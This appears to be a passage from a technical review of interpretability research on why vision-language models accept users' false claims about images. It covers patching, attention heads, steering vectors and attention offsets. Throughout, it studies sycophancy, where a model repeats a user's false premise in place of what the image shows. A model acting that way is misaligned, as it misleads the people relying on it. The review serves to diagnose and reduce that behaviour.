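Thube locates the effect in "mid-to-late cross-attention layers", where text and image supposedly come together. But LLaVA-1.5, the model Thube patched, has no cross-attention layers, unlike Llama-3.2-Vision. Thube must have patched ordinary self-attention layers, which process text and image tokens alike, so restoring the correct answer there doesn't by itself point to a fault in how the model combines the two.

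The most effective layers to patch were 7 and 8 of 32, which are not late. According to *Where Reliability Lives in Vision-Language Models* (2026), the correct answer begins to stand out in LLaVA-1.5 around layer 21, and the effect peaks at layer 24. Layers 7 and 8 would count as late only if the patches covered just the first few layers.

A bigger problem is that the source run answered FALSE. The patch may have transferred only that word, or a general tendency to reject statements. A finished answer is unlikely at such an early layer, but Chen and colleagues' opinion heads show that an activation can influence an answer several layers before the logit lens detects it. One could test this by patching the same activations into runs where LLaVA correctly accepts a true statement. If those answers also changed to FALSE, the patch's effect would not depend on what the image shows. Thube reports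 that the effects held up against a control that used random source runs. But LLaVA answers TRUE so often that a random source would usually carry TRUE, so this control does not rule out the possibility that the patch transferred only the word FALSE.

It is also doubtful that LLaVA perceived these scenes correctly. When Thube reversed a statement, for example by replacing "left" with "right", LLaVA changed its verdict in only 1.2% of cases. A model that gives the same verdict on both versions may not have detected which side the object is on. Since FALSE is the right answer in every patching trial, a patch could succeed without using any information from the image.

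Zhang (2026), in *Encoded but Disconnected*, tested whether patching can correct an error without simply copying the answer from another run. The errors were wrong answers to yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in a photograph, with no false claim by a user. Zhang patched each error only from a run whose correct answer was the opposite of the error's own correct answer, and counted a success only if the model switched to the error's own correct answer. Under these conditions, patching the residual stream succeeded in 0 of 50 cases in LLaVA-1.5, 0 of 44 in Qwen2.5-VL and at most 1 of 50 at any one place in InternVL3.

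This rule is too strict for questions with only two answers. Suppose the correct answer is "yes" but the model says "no". The source run must be one where the model correctly answered "no", so the patch pushes the model towards the answer it was already giving. It would be surprising if that ever produced a "yes". Zhang's design therefore made success nearly impossible on these questions, whereas MATS made it too easy. Colour questions avoid this problem because a source run on a green car favours neither "red" nor "blue".

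Zhang also found that in 68 to 91% of these errors, the logit lens ranked the correct answer first in at least one middle layer. This may not be strong evidence for suppression, because the middle layers seem to favour "yes" whatever the image shows. When the model wrongly said "no", they ranked "yes" first in at least 95% of cases, but when it wrongly said "yes", they ranked the correct "no" first in fewer than 5%.

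### Replacing feed-forward outputs

Patching feed-forward blocks gives the highest success rate. *Mechanistic Analysis and Inference-Time Control of Modality Conflict in VLMs* introduces CLEVR-CONFLICT, a controlled dataset of images paired with text that contradicts them. LLaVA-v1.6 followed the image in only 9.2% of these conflicts, while Qwen2.5-VL followed it in 80.7%. Replacing feed-forward outputs in the layers where each model's answer becomes fixed flipped 73.3% of Qwen's text-following answers, but only 23.4% of LLaVA's.

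These percentages are hard to compare because the two models followed the text at very different rates before patching. Qwen followed it in at most 19.3% of the conflicts, so flipping 73.3% of those answers changes about 14 in every 100. LLaVA followed it in up to 90.8%, so flipping 23.4% changes about 21 in every 100. If every flipped answer matched the image, Qwen would follow the image in about 95% of conflicts and LLaVA in about 30%.

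The paper attributes the gap to Qwen's decision being concentrated in a few places while LLaVA's is spread over many. That may be right, but there are at least two other possible explanations. First, Qwen rarely followed the text, so in the cases where it did, it may have favored the false answer so slightly that almost any intervention would reverse it. Second, the two models' answers form at different depths. LLaVA's forms in the middle of the network, so attention heads in many later layers can bring the false text back in. Qwen's changes sharply in the late layers, where patching in values from a run that answered correctly is more likely to insert an answer that has already formed.

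The feed-forward blocks were necessary but not sufficient for the text to override the image. They enforced the answer that the language model was biased toward only when conflicting text had already activated it. This makes sense because a feed-forward block can't retrieve "blue" from the user's sentence, so an attention head has to do that before the block can amplify the word. The amplification can be large. In *Where Reliability Lives in Vision-Language Models*, feed-forward blocks accounted for 48 to 82% of the growth in the correct answer's lead at the peak layer, depending on the model family.

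The researchers used these results to build an offset vector, a fixed change to the activations that makes a model rely more on the image or more on the text, without retraining. Since it works in both directions, it controls which source the model follows, regardless of which is correct. If a caption were right and the image misleading, steering towards the image would make the answers worse. The findings also held on ordinary photographs from the COCO dataset.

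### Heads that drive or resist a false answer

*Causal Evidence for Attention Head Imbalance in Modality Conflict Hallucination* (Jiang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough patching study of false premises in questions about images. It uses MMMC, the dataset from *Robust Multimodal Large Language Models Against Modality Conflict* (2025). One example pairs an image of a dog surfing on the sea with the question "What color is the ball?" There is no ball in the image, but a model may answer that it is green.

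Each misleading question in MMMC comes with a neutral one about the same image. Jiang and colleagues took 256 such pairs in which the false premise concerned an object. They copied the output of one attention head at a time from the neutral run into the misled run and measured how this changed the model's preference for the claimed answer, which they call the hallucination advantage (A):

A = log p(claimed answer) − log p(image-consistent answer)

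importance of a head = average of (A in the misled run − A after patching that head)

Both answers are single tokens whose probabilities are computed from the same set of logits, so the normalising terms cancel and A is the logit difference with its sign reversed. A head's importance is therefore LD patched − LD misled, which is the numerator of the restoration score. In the car example, if the misled run has a logit difference of −2 and patching one head raises it to −1.8, that head's importance is 0.2. It is a driving head, because its original output favoured "blue". If patching another head lowers the difference to −2.3, that head's importance is −0.3 and it is a resisting head.

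The five models, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, all had both kinds of head, mostly in the middle and deep layers. On average, the driving scores added up to about 1.5 times the resisting scores. Resistance was more concentrated, with the five strongest heads supplying 27% of the total, compared with 14% for the five strongest driving heads. The rankings were fairly stable. When Jiang and colleagues split their examples in half and ranked the heads on each half, the two lists of the top 30 driving heads overlapped by 80%, and the two lists of resisting heads overlapped by 65%.

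Giving a resisting head its output from the neutral prompt makes the false answer more likely, so these heads favour the correct answer more strongly in the misled run than their neutral outputs would. Something in the model evidently responds to the conflict, which fits the suppression reading, where two answers compete, better than the view that the model has lost the image information. But Jiang and colleagues stress that the heads' names describe only their effect on the answer. A head could respond to an odd question without carrying any information about the image.

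Next, Jiang and colleagues switched off whole groups of heads while the models answered 500 new questions. In all five models, switching off the driving heads led to fewer false-premise answers, and switching off the resisting heads led to more. Switching off the same number of randomly chosen heads changed little. This control isn't very demanding, because the driving heads were picked for their large effects and most random heads have small ones. The resisting heads are a better comparison because they also have large effects. Switching them off made the problem worse, so the improvement from switching off the driving heads can't just be a result of damaging important heads.

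They then tested whether the driving heads found with false objects also mattered for attribute conflicts, which concern a property such as colour, and relation conflicts, which concern how objects relate to each other. They also tested the heads on SCI, a separate benchmark in which the text swaps one object for another. The table gives the percentage of answers that followed the false premise before and after they switched off the driving heads.

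| Model | Object | Attribute | Relation | SCI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 28.8 → 22.5 | 55.4 → 48.4 | 56.9 → 47.4 | 64.0 → 48.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 30.5 → 25.9 | 55.7 → 44.3 | 58.8 → 55.5 | 44.6 → 39.1 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 44.4 → 22.4 | 65.4 → 33.0 | 67.7 → 47.7 | 94.8 → 76.1 |
| InternVL3-8B | 69.0 → 42.9 | 84.9 → 59.1 | 80.3 → 62.3 | 94.0 → 75.6 |
| LLaVA-7B | 86.4 → 66.1 | 94.3 → 77.4 | 92.5 → 79.5 | 99.2 → 95.0 |

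All 20 rates went down, so the heads don't just respond to missing objects. In the attribute column, which is closest to the red car example, LLaVA-NeXT's rate fell by half, but Qwen2.5-VL's fell only from 55% to 48%.

We don't know whether the driving heads carry the false premise or the answer. Chen and colleagues could separate these in text because they had the relabelled run. Jiang and colleagues didn't run the equivalent test for images, which would be to patch from a neutral run on a red car into a neutral run on a green one. Heads that mattered in that test would carry the answer, and heads that mattered only in misled runs would be specific to the false claim. Since the driving heads sit in the middle and deep layers, at least some of them probably carry answers in general, and a model needs those heads for ordinary questions too.

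### Fewer false answers, but not better ones

Switching off useful heads all the time would harm ordinary answers, so Jiang and colleagues built MACI, a method that switches them off only when it detects a conflict. MACI averages the activations of 40 resisting heads at the last token before the answer, and a linear probe turns this average into a probability that the question conflicts with the image. If the probability exceeds a threshold, MACI sets the driving heads to zero. The number of driving heads ranges from 30 in the Qwen models to 64 in LLaVA.

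Given one conflicting and one ordinary question, the detector scores the conflicting one higher 89 to 95% of the time for object conflicts. For attribute conflicts, which it wasn't trained on, this falls to 77 to 89%. Part of its success may come from the wording, because the conflicting and ordinary questions use the same images and differ only in their text. Asking the same question about images with and without the object would be a fairer test.

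The next table shows the effect of MACI on object conflicts. Accuracy is measured on the paired neutral questions, and a language model rated the quality of the answers from 0 to 4.

| Model | False-premise answers (%) | Accuracy on neutral questions (%) | Quality rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 28.8 → 24.1 | 78.2 → 77.7 | 2.96 → 2.87 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 30.5 → 26.4 | 74.7 → 74.6 | 2.94 → 2.94 |
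| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 44.4 → 26.2 | 71.9 → 70.0 | 2.70 → 2.63 |
| InternVL3-8B | 69.0 → 46.8 | 73.5 → 68.8 | 2.67 → 2.47 |
| LLaVA-7B | 86.4 → 67.6 | 63.4 → 56.9 | 2.52 → 2.44 |

MACI reduced false-premise answers in every model, and by more than any of the four other methods did. Switching the heads off unconditionally, without the gate, would have lowered the rates by only another 0.5 to 4 percentage points. The pattern was similar when a second language model judged the answers, with InternVL3's rate falling from 66.8% to 42.3%.

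Most of the false answers remain, however. InternVL3 still followed the false premise in 46.8% of cases, about two thirds of its original rate. Across the five models, the share of the original rate that remains ranges from 59% in LLaVA-NeXT to 87% in Qwen3-VL. The driving heads are part of the cause, but evidently either the false premise also affects the answer in other ways, or the signal for the image's answer is too weak even without those heads.

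The quality ratings are more worrying, because they fell in four of the five models and stayed the same in the other. InternVL3's false-premise rate fell by 22 percentage points, yet its average rating dropped by 0.2. If most of those answers had become good ones, the rating should have risen, unless something else got much worse. The false-premise rate doesn't show whether the answers became good because, as Jiang and colleagues note, it measures whether an answer follows the premise, not whether it is correct. "There is no ball" and an answer that misses the point both count as improvements on "the ball is green".

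The method that produces the fewest false answers doesn't always produce the best ones. On LLaVA-NeXT, OPERA, which changes how the model selects words without modifying its attention heads, reduced false-premise answers only from 44.4% to 40.9%. But it raised the quality rating to 2.86, compared with 2.63 for MACI. Neither measure shows how many misled answers changed to the image-consistent one, which is needed to determine how often the correct answer was restored.

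Accuracy on neutral questions fell most for InternVL3 and LLaVA, by 4.7 and 6.5 points. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the detector sometimes fires by mistake or that the driving heads in these models are less specific to conflicts. One would expect the latter if some of these heads carry answers in general.

### Turning heads up instead of off

Amplifying an attention head's output can show whether the head already carries the image's answer, but too weakly to determine the model's response. Hua, Yun and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Vision-Language Models Process Conflicting Information Across Modalities?*, paired images with wrong captions, such as a dog with "A photo of a cat", and asked the model to report either the image or the caption. For 100 conflicting pairs and both questions, they multiplied the output of one attention head at a time in Qwen2.5-VL by a number between −10 and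 10, at the last token of the prompt.

Hua and colleagues found three kinds of head. Amplifying an image promotion head makes the model report the image more often, even when the question is about the caption. Amplifying a caption promotion head does the reverse. The third kind, the router head, promotes whichever source the question asks about. Turning a router head down makes the model choose between the image and the caption more or less at random.

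They then took one head of each kind, multiplied its output by 10 and tested it on five datasets. The image promotion head modestly raised accuracy on questions about the image in all five. On CIFAR-10, a set of very small pictures where captions often misled the model, accuracy rose from 34.5% to 47.5%. On bird colours, the closest match to the red car, it rose only from 59.4% to 63.1%. The same head cut accuracy on questions about the caption of the bird pictures from 78.1% to 43.5%. So a head that brings back image-consistent answers steers the model towards the image without making it more truthful or more obedient, and the image happens to be right when a user makes a false claim about it.

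The router head (head 14 in layer 11) is closer to what we want. On the dataset where Hua and colleagues found it, amplifying it raised accuracy from 91.7% to 95.2% for images and from 86.0% to 92.3% for captions. Amplifying it also helped with image questions on the other four datasets, though it lowered accuracy on captions of bird colours by 4.9 points. However, these prompts specified which source to report. When a user says that the car is blue and asks for its colour, the prompt gives a router head less information about which source to use, because the question concerns the image but the user has already supplied an answer.

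Hua and colleagues also examined what the model represents when an image and its caption conflict. On photographs of everyday objects, linear probes could read both the image's label and the caption's label after the early layers, whichever one the question asked for. But the two labels weren't equally prominent. The researchers clustered the activations and measured whether the clusters matched the images or the captions. For CIFAR-100, a harder set of small pictures, the clusters matched the captions better even when the question was about the image. Across models and datasets, the gap between the two matches at the last layer closely predicted accuracy (correlation 0.94).

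Amplifying the image promotion head on CIFAR-100 narrowed the captions' advantage on this measure from 0.28 to 0.08 and raised accuracy from 31.4% to 41.5%. This fits the view that the image's answer was present but outweighed, since strengthening it a little restored some correct answers, although most answers were still wrong.

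## Can steering towards truth or away from agreement restore the answer?

Steering can restore image-consistent answers, and in the best case so far it did so for nearly all questions about simple coloured shapes. On photographs, it often removes the user's false answer without restoring the correct one. It can also make a model reject whatever the user says, and an experiment that uses only false claims won't detect this.

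To steer a model, a researcher adds the same vector to its activations for every input:

h′ = h + αv

Here h is the residual stream at a chosen layer and token position, v is the steering vector and α is the steering strength. A negative α moves h in the direction opposite to v.

A patch comes from the neutral run on the same photograph, so it may already contain "red". A steering vector is the same for every photograph, so if it restores "red" for a red car and "green" for a green one, the colour information must come from the misled runs.

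### How to build a steering vector

The usual method is to collect activations from two sets of examples, A and B, that differ in one property, and subtract the averages:

v = average activation over A − average activation over B

In an invented example, each activation has only two numbers. The model agrees with the user on two prompts, with activations (5, 1) and (3, 3), and disagrees on two others, with activations (2, 1) and (0, 3). The averages are (4, 2) and (1, 2), so v, their difference, is (3, 0). The second number varies between prompts but is unrelated to agreement, so it cancels out. Steering with α = −1 changes an activation of (4, 3) to (1, 3).

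Anything else that differs between the two sets also ends up in the vector v. If the agreeing replies all begin with "You're right", part of v will represent that phrase. Random vectors of the same length are a useful control. If they change the model's behaviour just as much, the direction of v doesn't matter.

### Three directions that are easy to confuse

"Steering towards truth" could refer to at least three vectors, which should affect true and false claims differently. The table assumes the car is red.

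| Direction | Sets it contrasts | Effect if the user says "The car is blue" | Effect if the user says "The car is red" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match with the image | Statements that fit their image; statements that don't | Subtracting the vector makes the model treat the claim as false | The same, although the claim is true |
| Agreement with the user | Replies that agree; replies that disagree | Subtracting the vector makes agreement less likely | The same, unless the vector is specific to false claims |
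| Preference for the image | Prompts that say to follow the image; prompts that say to follow the text | Adding the vector should bring back "red" | The answer should stay "red" |

Adding the match direction v to a model's activations doesn't directly make the model better at telling true claims from false ones. Suppose the later layers judge a claim by the dot product s = v·h, where h is the activation. Adding αv to h changes s to s + α|v|², which shifts every claim by the same amount and leaves the gap between true and false claims unchanged. Multiplying s by a factor greater than 1 would widen the gap. A fixed vector can improve the model's judgement only indirectly, by changing how later layers process the image.

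The agreement direction depends on which replies go into the two sets. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) defines sycophantic agreement as repeating a user's false claim, and genuine agreement as agreeing with a true one. It counts only cases in which the model gives the right answer to a neutral prompt. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn, 2026) reports that the 2025 study found separate directions for the two in text models and could steer each independently. So steering may be able to reduce agreement with false claims without changing agreement with true ones, but only if the researcher includes true claims when building the vector.

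Steering the model towards the image should be harmless when the user is right, unless the photograph is so dark that the user's statement is better evidence than the image.

### More perceptive or just more contrary?

Suppose steering raises the share of false claims about images that a model rejects from 30% to 70%. If it also raises the share of true claims the model rejects from 5% to 40%, it has mostly made the model more likely to disagree, whether or not the claim is true.

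Signal detection theory, which comes from psychology and engineering, separates the ability to tell two kinds of case apart from the readiness to give one of the answers. It assumes that each claim produces some amount of evidence against it, and that the model rejects the claim when this evidence passes a threshold. The measure of discrimination, d′, is the distance between the average evidence for false claims and for true ones, in standard deviations:

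d′ = z(share of false claims rejected) − z(share of true claims rejected)

The function z converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 70% becomes 0.524. d′ is −0.524 − (−1.645) = 1.12 before steering and 0.524 − (−0.253) = 0.78 after. After steering, the model rejects far more false claims but is worse at telling them from true ones.

| Case | False claims rejected | True claims rejected | d′ |
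|---|---|---|---|
| Before steering | 30% | 5% | 1.12 |
| After steering | 70% | 40% | 0.78 |
| Lower threshold only | 70% | 28% | 1.12 |
| Better discrimination | 70% | 5% | 2.17 |

The model in the third row perceives exactly as much as before but needs less evidence to reject a claim. It rejects as many false claims as the steered model but fewer true ones, so steering has both moved the threshold and made the model somewhat worse at telling true claims from false ones.

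The steered model discriminates less well between true and false claims, but overall accuracy doesn't reveal this. With equal numbers of each, steering raises accuracy from 62.5% to 65% because the original model accepted far too many claims.

The calculation assumes that the evidence for true and for false claims follows normal distributions of equal variance. If that is doubtful, a researcher can take the unsteered model's scores for accepting and rejecting each claim, and move the threshold until the model rejects 40% of true claims. If the model then rejects at least 70% of false claims, steering was no better than moving the threshold.

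For open questions, answers that match neither the image nor the claim need their own count, as they do in patching.

### Steering towards the image

In *Evaluating and Steering Modality Preferences in Multi-modal LLMs*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025) built a preference direction for a method they called modality preference steering (MPS). Their benchmark, MC², has 2,000 photographs, each paired with a question and a short text that supports a different answer. For example, one photograph shows a cake shaped like a fire truck, while its text describes a police car. Every model they tested answered over 95% of the questions correctly from the photograph alone or from the text alone, so a wrong answer to the combined input is unlikely to come from poor perception.

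One steering method gives a model each question twice, once with an instruction to rely on the image and once with an instruction to rely on the text. At the last token of the prompt, it subtracts the image-instruction activation from the text-instruction activation, then averages the differences over many questions. The resulting vector points towards the text, so the method subtracts it at every token in one layer to steer the model towards the image. That layer was chosen because the difference there was large and consistent.

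MPS intervenes strongly because it scales the steering vector to the length of an average activation. Adding a vector of that length at right angles to an average activation turns the activation by 45 degrees. In LLaVA-OneVision-7B, the share of image-consistent answers peaked at 57.1% at about this strength. The share fell to 32.6% at 1.5 times that strength and to 3.9% at twice that strength, where the model's language broke down.

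MPS raised the share of Qwen2-VL-7B's answers that matched the image from 15.3% to 48.1%, compared with 32.3% for a plain instruction to follow the image. But each question had only two options, one matching the image and one matching the text, so a model that avoided the text's option had to choose the image's. This format therefore can't show whether MPS restored the right answer or only made the model avoid the wrong one.

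In *Beyond Modality Preference*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) let the models answer in their own words, which distinguishes the two. They tested MPS on MC² and on MMCD, a set of 5,600 drawings of simple shapes with captions that may give the wrong colour. A typical item pairs a black star with the caption "an image of a green star", and the model must name the star's colour. The table shows the percentage of each kind of answer before and after steering towards the image, with the remainder in the last column.

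| Benchmark | Model | Image-consistent | Text-consistent | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMCD | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 6.9 → 94.1 | 93.1 → 1.7 | 0 → 4 |
| MMCD | InternVL3-8B | 36.8 → 77.6 | 62.6 → 18.0 | 1 → 4 |
| MC² | Qwen3-VL-8B | 47.3 → 60.0 | 42.2 → 27.6 | 11 → 12 |
| MC² | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 32.7 → 51.8 | 55.3 → 10.6 | 12 → 38 |
| MC² | LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 33.5 → 43.7 | 54.6 → 25.4 | 12 → 31 |
| MC² | InternVL3-8B | 30.1 → 29.9 | 56.8 → 15.0 | 13 → 55 |

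The first row shows the clearest restoration. MMCD has eight colours, so a model that avoided the caption's colour and guessed among the rest would be right about one time in seven. With steering, Qwen2.5-VL was right 94% of the time. The vector can't have supplied the colours, because it was the same for every drawing and came from MC² photographs. The model must therefore still have had access to the right colour despite the misleading caption. This result doesn't show whether the model had already identified the colour without reporting it, or whether steering increased the image's influence on its answer.

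The last row shows the opposite result. Steering removed about three quarters of InternVL3's text-consistent answers on MC², but its image-consistent answers stayed at 30%, and more than half of its answers matched neither the image nor the text. On CLASH, another set of photographs with false captions, steering InternVL3 towards the image lowered its image-consistent answers from 62.1% to 47.6%.

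InternVL3 answered 82.5% of the MC² questions correctly when it had only the image, so it wasn't failing because it couldn't see the photographs. With the false text present, telling it to answer from the image brought its image-consistent answers to 41.9%, and a method by Pan and colleagues that redirects the attention of 30 heads brought them to 51.7%. The image's answer was therefore recoverable in many of these cases, but MPS failed to recover it.

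One possible explanation is that the vector was too strong. Pan and colleagues used a quarter of the standard strength for Qwen3-VL to keep its answers stable, and the full strength for the other three models. Qwen3-VL gained 87 image-consistent answers for every 100 text-consistent ones it lost, while Qwen2.5-VL gained 43 and LLaVA-OneVision 35. Qwen2.5-VL's answers also grew from about 7 to 22 tokens, which suggests that steering affected more than the model's choice between image and text. But the four models differ in other ways, so only a test of several strengths on each could confirm that explanation.

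A single vector may also suit some questions better than others. On PhD, a benchmark that includes images with misleading text, MPS raised Qwen2-VL's accuracy on questions about objects from 8.0% to 51.5%, but left it at 10.0% on questions about attributes, the type closest to the question about the car's colour. Zhang and colleagues suggest that one global vector can't capture the details that such questions depend on. The method failed on LLaVA-1.5-7B because the model barely responded to the instructions meant to produce the contrast.

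Steering towards the image discards useful information when the text is true. When Pan and colleagues rewrote the MC² texts to agree with the photographs, the four models scored 9 to 11 points higher with this text than with the image alone. A vector that made a model ignore all text would remove that gain.

To avoid this, a system has to work out which source to trust. Zhang and colleagues tried this on questions in which they had degraded either the image or the text. They removed each source in turn, measured how far the probability of the model's answer dropped, and steered towards the source whose removal caused the larger drop. This identified the reliable source 85.3% of the time and raised Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy from 49.1% to 58.2%. But the method is unlikely to work as well against a confident false claim. If the claim makes the model answer "blue", removing it will cause the larger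 drop, and the method will steer towards the claim.

These experiments all used captions or background text rather than assertions by a user. If models accept users' false claims partly because they tend to agree with people, a preference direction may not capture that tendency.

### Steering away from agreement

Much of what we know about agreement directions comes from text-only models. In *Playing Devil's Advocate*, Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026) built a sycophancy vector from about 2,000 pairs of sycophantic and honest answers. They steered Gemma 2 27B and Qwen 3 32B away from it on philosophical questions where the user had already stated an opinion. Before steering, Gemma sided with the user about 60% of the time, and steering lowered this by 9 percentage points.

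Vectors that weren't built to target sycophancy also reduced it. Kelkar and colleagues took ready-made vectors for the roles of sceptic, judge and devil's advocate, each built by comparing the model in that role with its usual behaviour. On average, these reduced the preference for the agreeing answer 68% as much as the sycophancy vector did in Gemma and 98% as much in Qwen, even though they were nearly at right angles to that vector. Steering in many different directions can therefore make a model less agreeable, so finding a direction that works doesn't identify the cause of the agreement.

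In Qwen, the direction of the steering vector may hardly matter, and some of the improvement may come from disturbing the model in any way. Ten random vectors of the same length lowered the agreeing answer's logit relative to the other answer by 0.76 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.91. The effects of the three role vectors were only 1.0 to 1.7 standard deviations beyond that average, and the sycophancy vector's effect wasn't clearly different from that of random vectors. The role vectors passed this control in Gemma, where random vectors lowered the relative logit by only 0.15 and the role vectors' effects were 2.5 to 3.8 standard deviations beyond that.

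Philosophical opinions have no agreed right answer, so Kelkar and colleagues also gave Qwen eight true factual claims and eight false ones, such as "water is a chemical element". Qwen stated the correct fact in all 16 cases when steered with the sceptic, judge or sycophancy vector. This control is appropriate but weak, because a model that rejected 30% of true claims would still accept all eight about 6% of the time. The unsteered model also got all 16 right, so the test can't show whether steering restores correct answers.

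An agreement vector built from one kind of conversation may not work on another. Baez and colleagues created conversations in which the user makes a false factual claim or states a strong opinion, the model objects, and the user insists without giving a reason. They built one vector from the factual conversations and one from the opinion conversations, then tested each on both kinds. The table shows how many percentage points the rate of sycophantic replies changed between each vector's most negative and most positive strengths.

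| Model | Factual cases, factual vector | Factual cases, opinion vector | Opinion cases, opinion vector | Opinion cases, factual vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 68 | 64 | 80 | 82 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22 | 11 | 59 | 19 |

In Gemma, the two vectors were practically interchangeable and pointed in similar directions (cosine similarity 0.84, where 1 means the same direction). In Llama, they were almost unrelated (−0.11). In each kind of conversation, the mismatched vector had a much weaker effect than the matching one. A false claim about a photograph concerns a fact, so a vector built from opinions might work in one vision-language model and fail in another.

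How the user applies pressure may also matter. In patching experiments on Llama, Chen and colleagues found that the model's response to bare pushback relies on partly different attention heads than its response to a stated wrong answer. Baez and colleagues used only pushback, so their vectors may not suit a claim such as "The car is blue".

It is also unclear how much of what these vectors represent is wording. A simple classifier given only the text of Gemma's replies to factual claims ranked a sycophantic reply above a non-sycophantic one 97% of the time, compared with 98% for a linear probe on the activations. If the vectors largely represent phrases such as "You are absolutely right", subtracting them should suppress those phrases even when the user is right. The factual conversations can't be used to test this, because the user is always wrong in them.

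Even a vector that reliably controls sycophancy may capture only part of how the model produces it. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu (2026), in *From Trait Vectors to Circuits*, tested this in Qwen2.5-7B. They ran the same questions with an instruction to be sycophantic and with an instruction not to be, and built a vector v from the difference. Then they replaced only the component along v in the sycophantic run:

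h′ = h_syc + v [v · (h_normal − h_syc)]

Here v has length 1, and h_syc and h_normal are the activations at the same position in the two runs. Replacing only the component along v removed 29.7% of the difference in how strongly the runs favoured sycophantic answers. Replacing everything except that component removed 48.5%, and replacing the whole activation removed 80.8%. The direction is therefore a cause of sycophancy in these runs, but most of the effect depends on other parts of the activation.

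Steering seems to work through a small part of the model. A network of 2,998 connections after layer 20 carried nearly all of its effect, while reproducing most of the sycophancy caused by the instruction took about 100,000 connections. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the larger network spans the whole model. Still, Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu conclude that a steering vector may not use the path that normally produces the behaviour. Restoring "red" by steering away from agreement therefore wouldn't prove that agreement had suppressed it.

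Such steering can also help only to the extent that a tendency to agree causes the wrong answer. Eldagla and colleagues attribute the wrong answers of models that read chest X-rays to uncertainty instead.

### Vectors that supply an answer and vectors that help find it

Some steering vectors appear to improve how a model uses an image. In *Textual Steering Vectors Can Improve Visual Understanding in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025), Gan, Fu and colleagues took vectors from the text-only language models on which three vision-language models are based. To make a vector for spatial relations, they averaged the activations of words that express such relations and subtracted the average for other words in the same sentences. Adding this vector to PaliGemma2-3B raised its accuracy on spatial questions from 76.0% to 83.3%. The largest gain in counting was 3.3 percentage points.

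The test sets had only 150 questions each, so these gains amount to 11 and 5 more correct answers. The results on other datasets are stronger. Without retuning the layer or strength, mean-difference vectors raised accuracy by an average of 7.6 points across three models and five datasets, compared with 1.0 for prompting. Idefics3-8B's accuracy at counting objects in computer-generated scenes rose from 59.8% to 94.0%.

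A vector for spatial relations in general doesn't encode whether the cup is to the left or the right of the plate. If it makes the model answer correctly more often, it probably helps the later layers use the image, which is how a fixed vector can indirectly improve discrimination. But the higher accuracy could also come from correcting a bias toward one answer. Reporting d′ for "left" and "right" would separate these explanations.

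The same study shows that a vector can easily supply an answer instead of restoring the one based on the image. Gan and colleagues added a vector for "red" to the image tokens of a yellow-orange picture in PaliGemma2-10B. As they increased the strength, the model's most likely answer changed from yellow-orange to orange and then to red. That vector would appear to restore the correct answer for a red car after any false claim, but it would also make the model call a yellow car red. Testing the vector on cars of several colours would expose this.

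Averaging can also destroy a useful correction. Parekh, Khayatan and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Steer*, steered LLaVA-1.5 on yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in a photograph. For each question, they appended the right answer in one run and the wrong answer in another, and used the difference between the activations as a vector. On the easiest of three question sets, accuracy changed from 84.1% without steering to:

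- 83.7% with a random vector
- 83.5% with the average of all the vectors
- 87.7% with a vector that a small trained network predicted for each question
- 89.9% with each question's own vector

Parekh and colleagues attribute the average vector's failure to the variety of objects in the questions. Another likely reason is that the vectors partly cancel, because the right answer is "yes" for half the questions and "no" for the other half.

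The best result used a vector built from each question's right answer, so it has the same weakness as a patch. The trained network is more informative because it predicts a vector for a new question using only LLaVA's activations before the model answers. Those activations must therefore contain information that can correct some of LLaVA's errors. None of these questions included a false claim, but the same method could be applied to misled runs, with true claims included in both the training and test sets.

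## Does strengthening the image's influence restore the answer?

Strengthening the image's influence restores some of the answers that false text displaces. In the most successful experiment, four models regained 41% to 85% of the accuracy they had lost to misleading texts about photographs. But the intervention nearly cut parts of the models off from the text, so its effect partly resembles deleting the false claim. In an earlier experiment, the model became less likely to accept users' claims, whether true or false.

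### How to raise attention to the image

An attention head first computes a score for every token it can read from. A function called the softmax then turns the scores into shares that add up to 100%, each proportional to e^score, and the head copies information from the tokens in those proportions. To strengthen the image, a researcher adds an offset b to the scores of all image tokens before the softmax. He, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence*, give the general formula for a group of tokens whose total share was s:

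new share = e^b s / (1 + (e^b − 1) s)

Suppose a head gives 20% of its attention to the image, 10% to "The car is blue" and 70% to everything else. Adding 2 to the image's attention scores before the softmax multiplies the image's weight by e², or about 7.4, and the shares become 65%, 4% and 31%. The claim loses more than half of its share even though its own scores stay the same, so strengthening the image this way always weakens the text.

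Unlike a steering vector, the offset adds no content. It only changes the proportions in which a head mixes what is already there.

A different method is to enlarge the visual features. If a researcher doubles what an attention head copies from each image token, the claim contributes as much to the head's output as before, and that output may grow beyond its normal range. Doubling the image tokens' vectors in the residual stream has little effect at first, because most of these models rescale each vector to a standard length before it reaches the attention heads.

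A uniform offset also leaves the image tokens' relative shares of attention unchanged, so a head that attends to the road instead of the car will attend even more to the road.

Even so, extra attention can improve answers when nobody has made a false claim. In *RL Teaches VLMs Where to Attend but Not How to Perceive*, Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen model on games with reinforcement learning. Its attention to the game images rose slightly, and its accuracy on questions about them rose by up to 11 percentage points. Adding a fixed offset to the untrained model recovered part of that gain. In *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?* (2026), doubling a model's attention to image tokens while it re-examined an image raised the accuracy of its reasoning variant by 18.2%.

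False claims also seem to draw attention away from the image. *Stress Tests REVEAL Fragile Temporal and Visual Grounding in Video-Language Models* (2026) reports that questions containing a false claim lowered attention to the video in every layer, especially the late ones. In *Pointing to a Llama and Call it a Camel*, Pi, Miao and colleagues (2025) found that at layer 10, the image kept 59% of its earlier share of attention after a user gave an opinion, while the rest of the text kept 66%.

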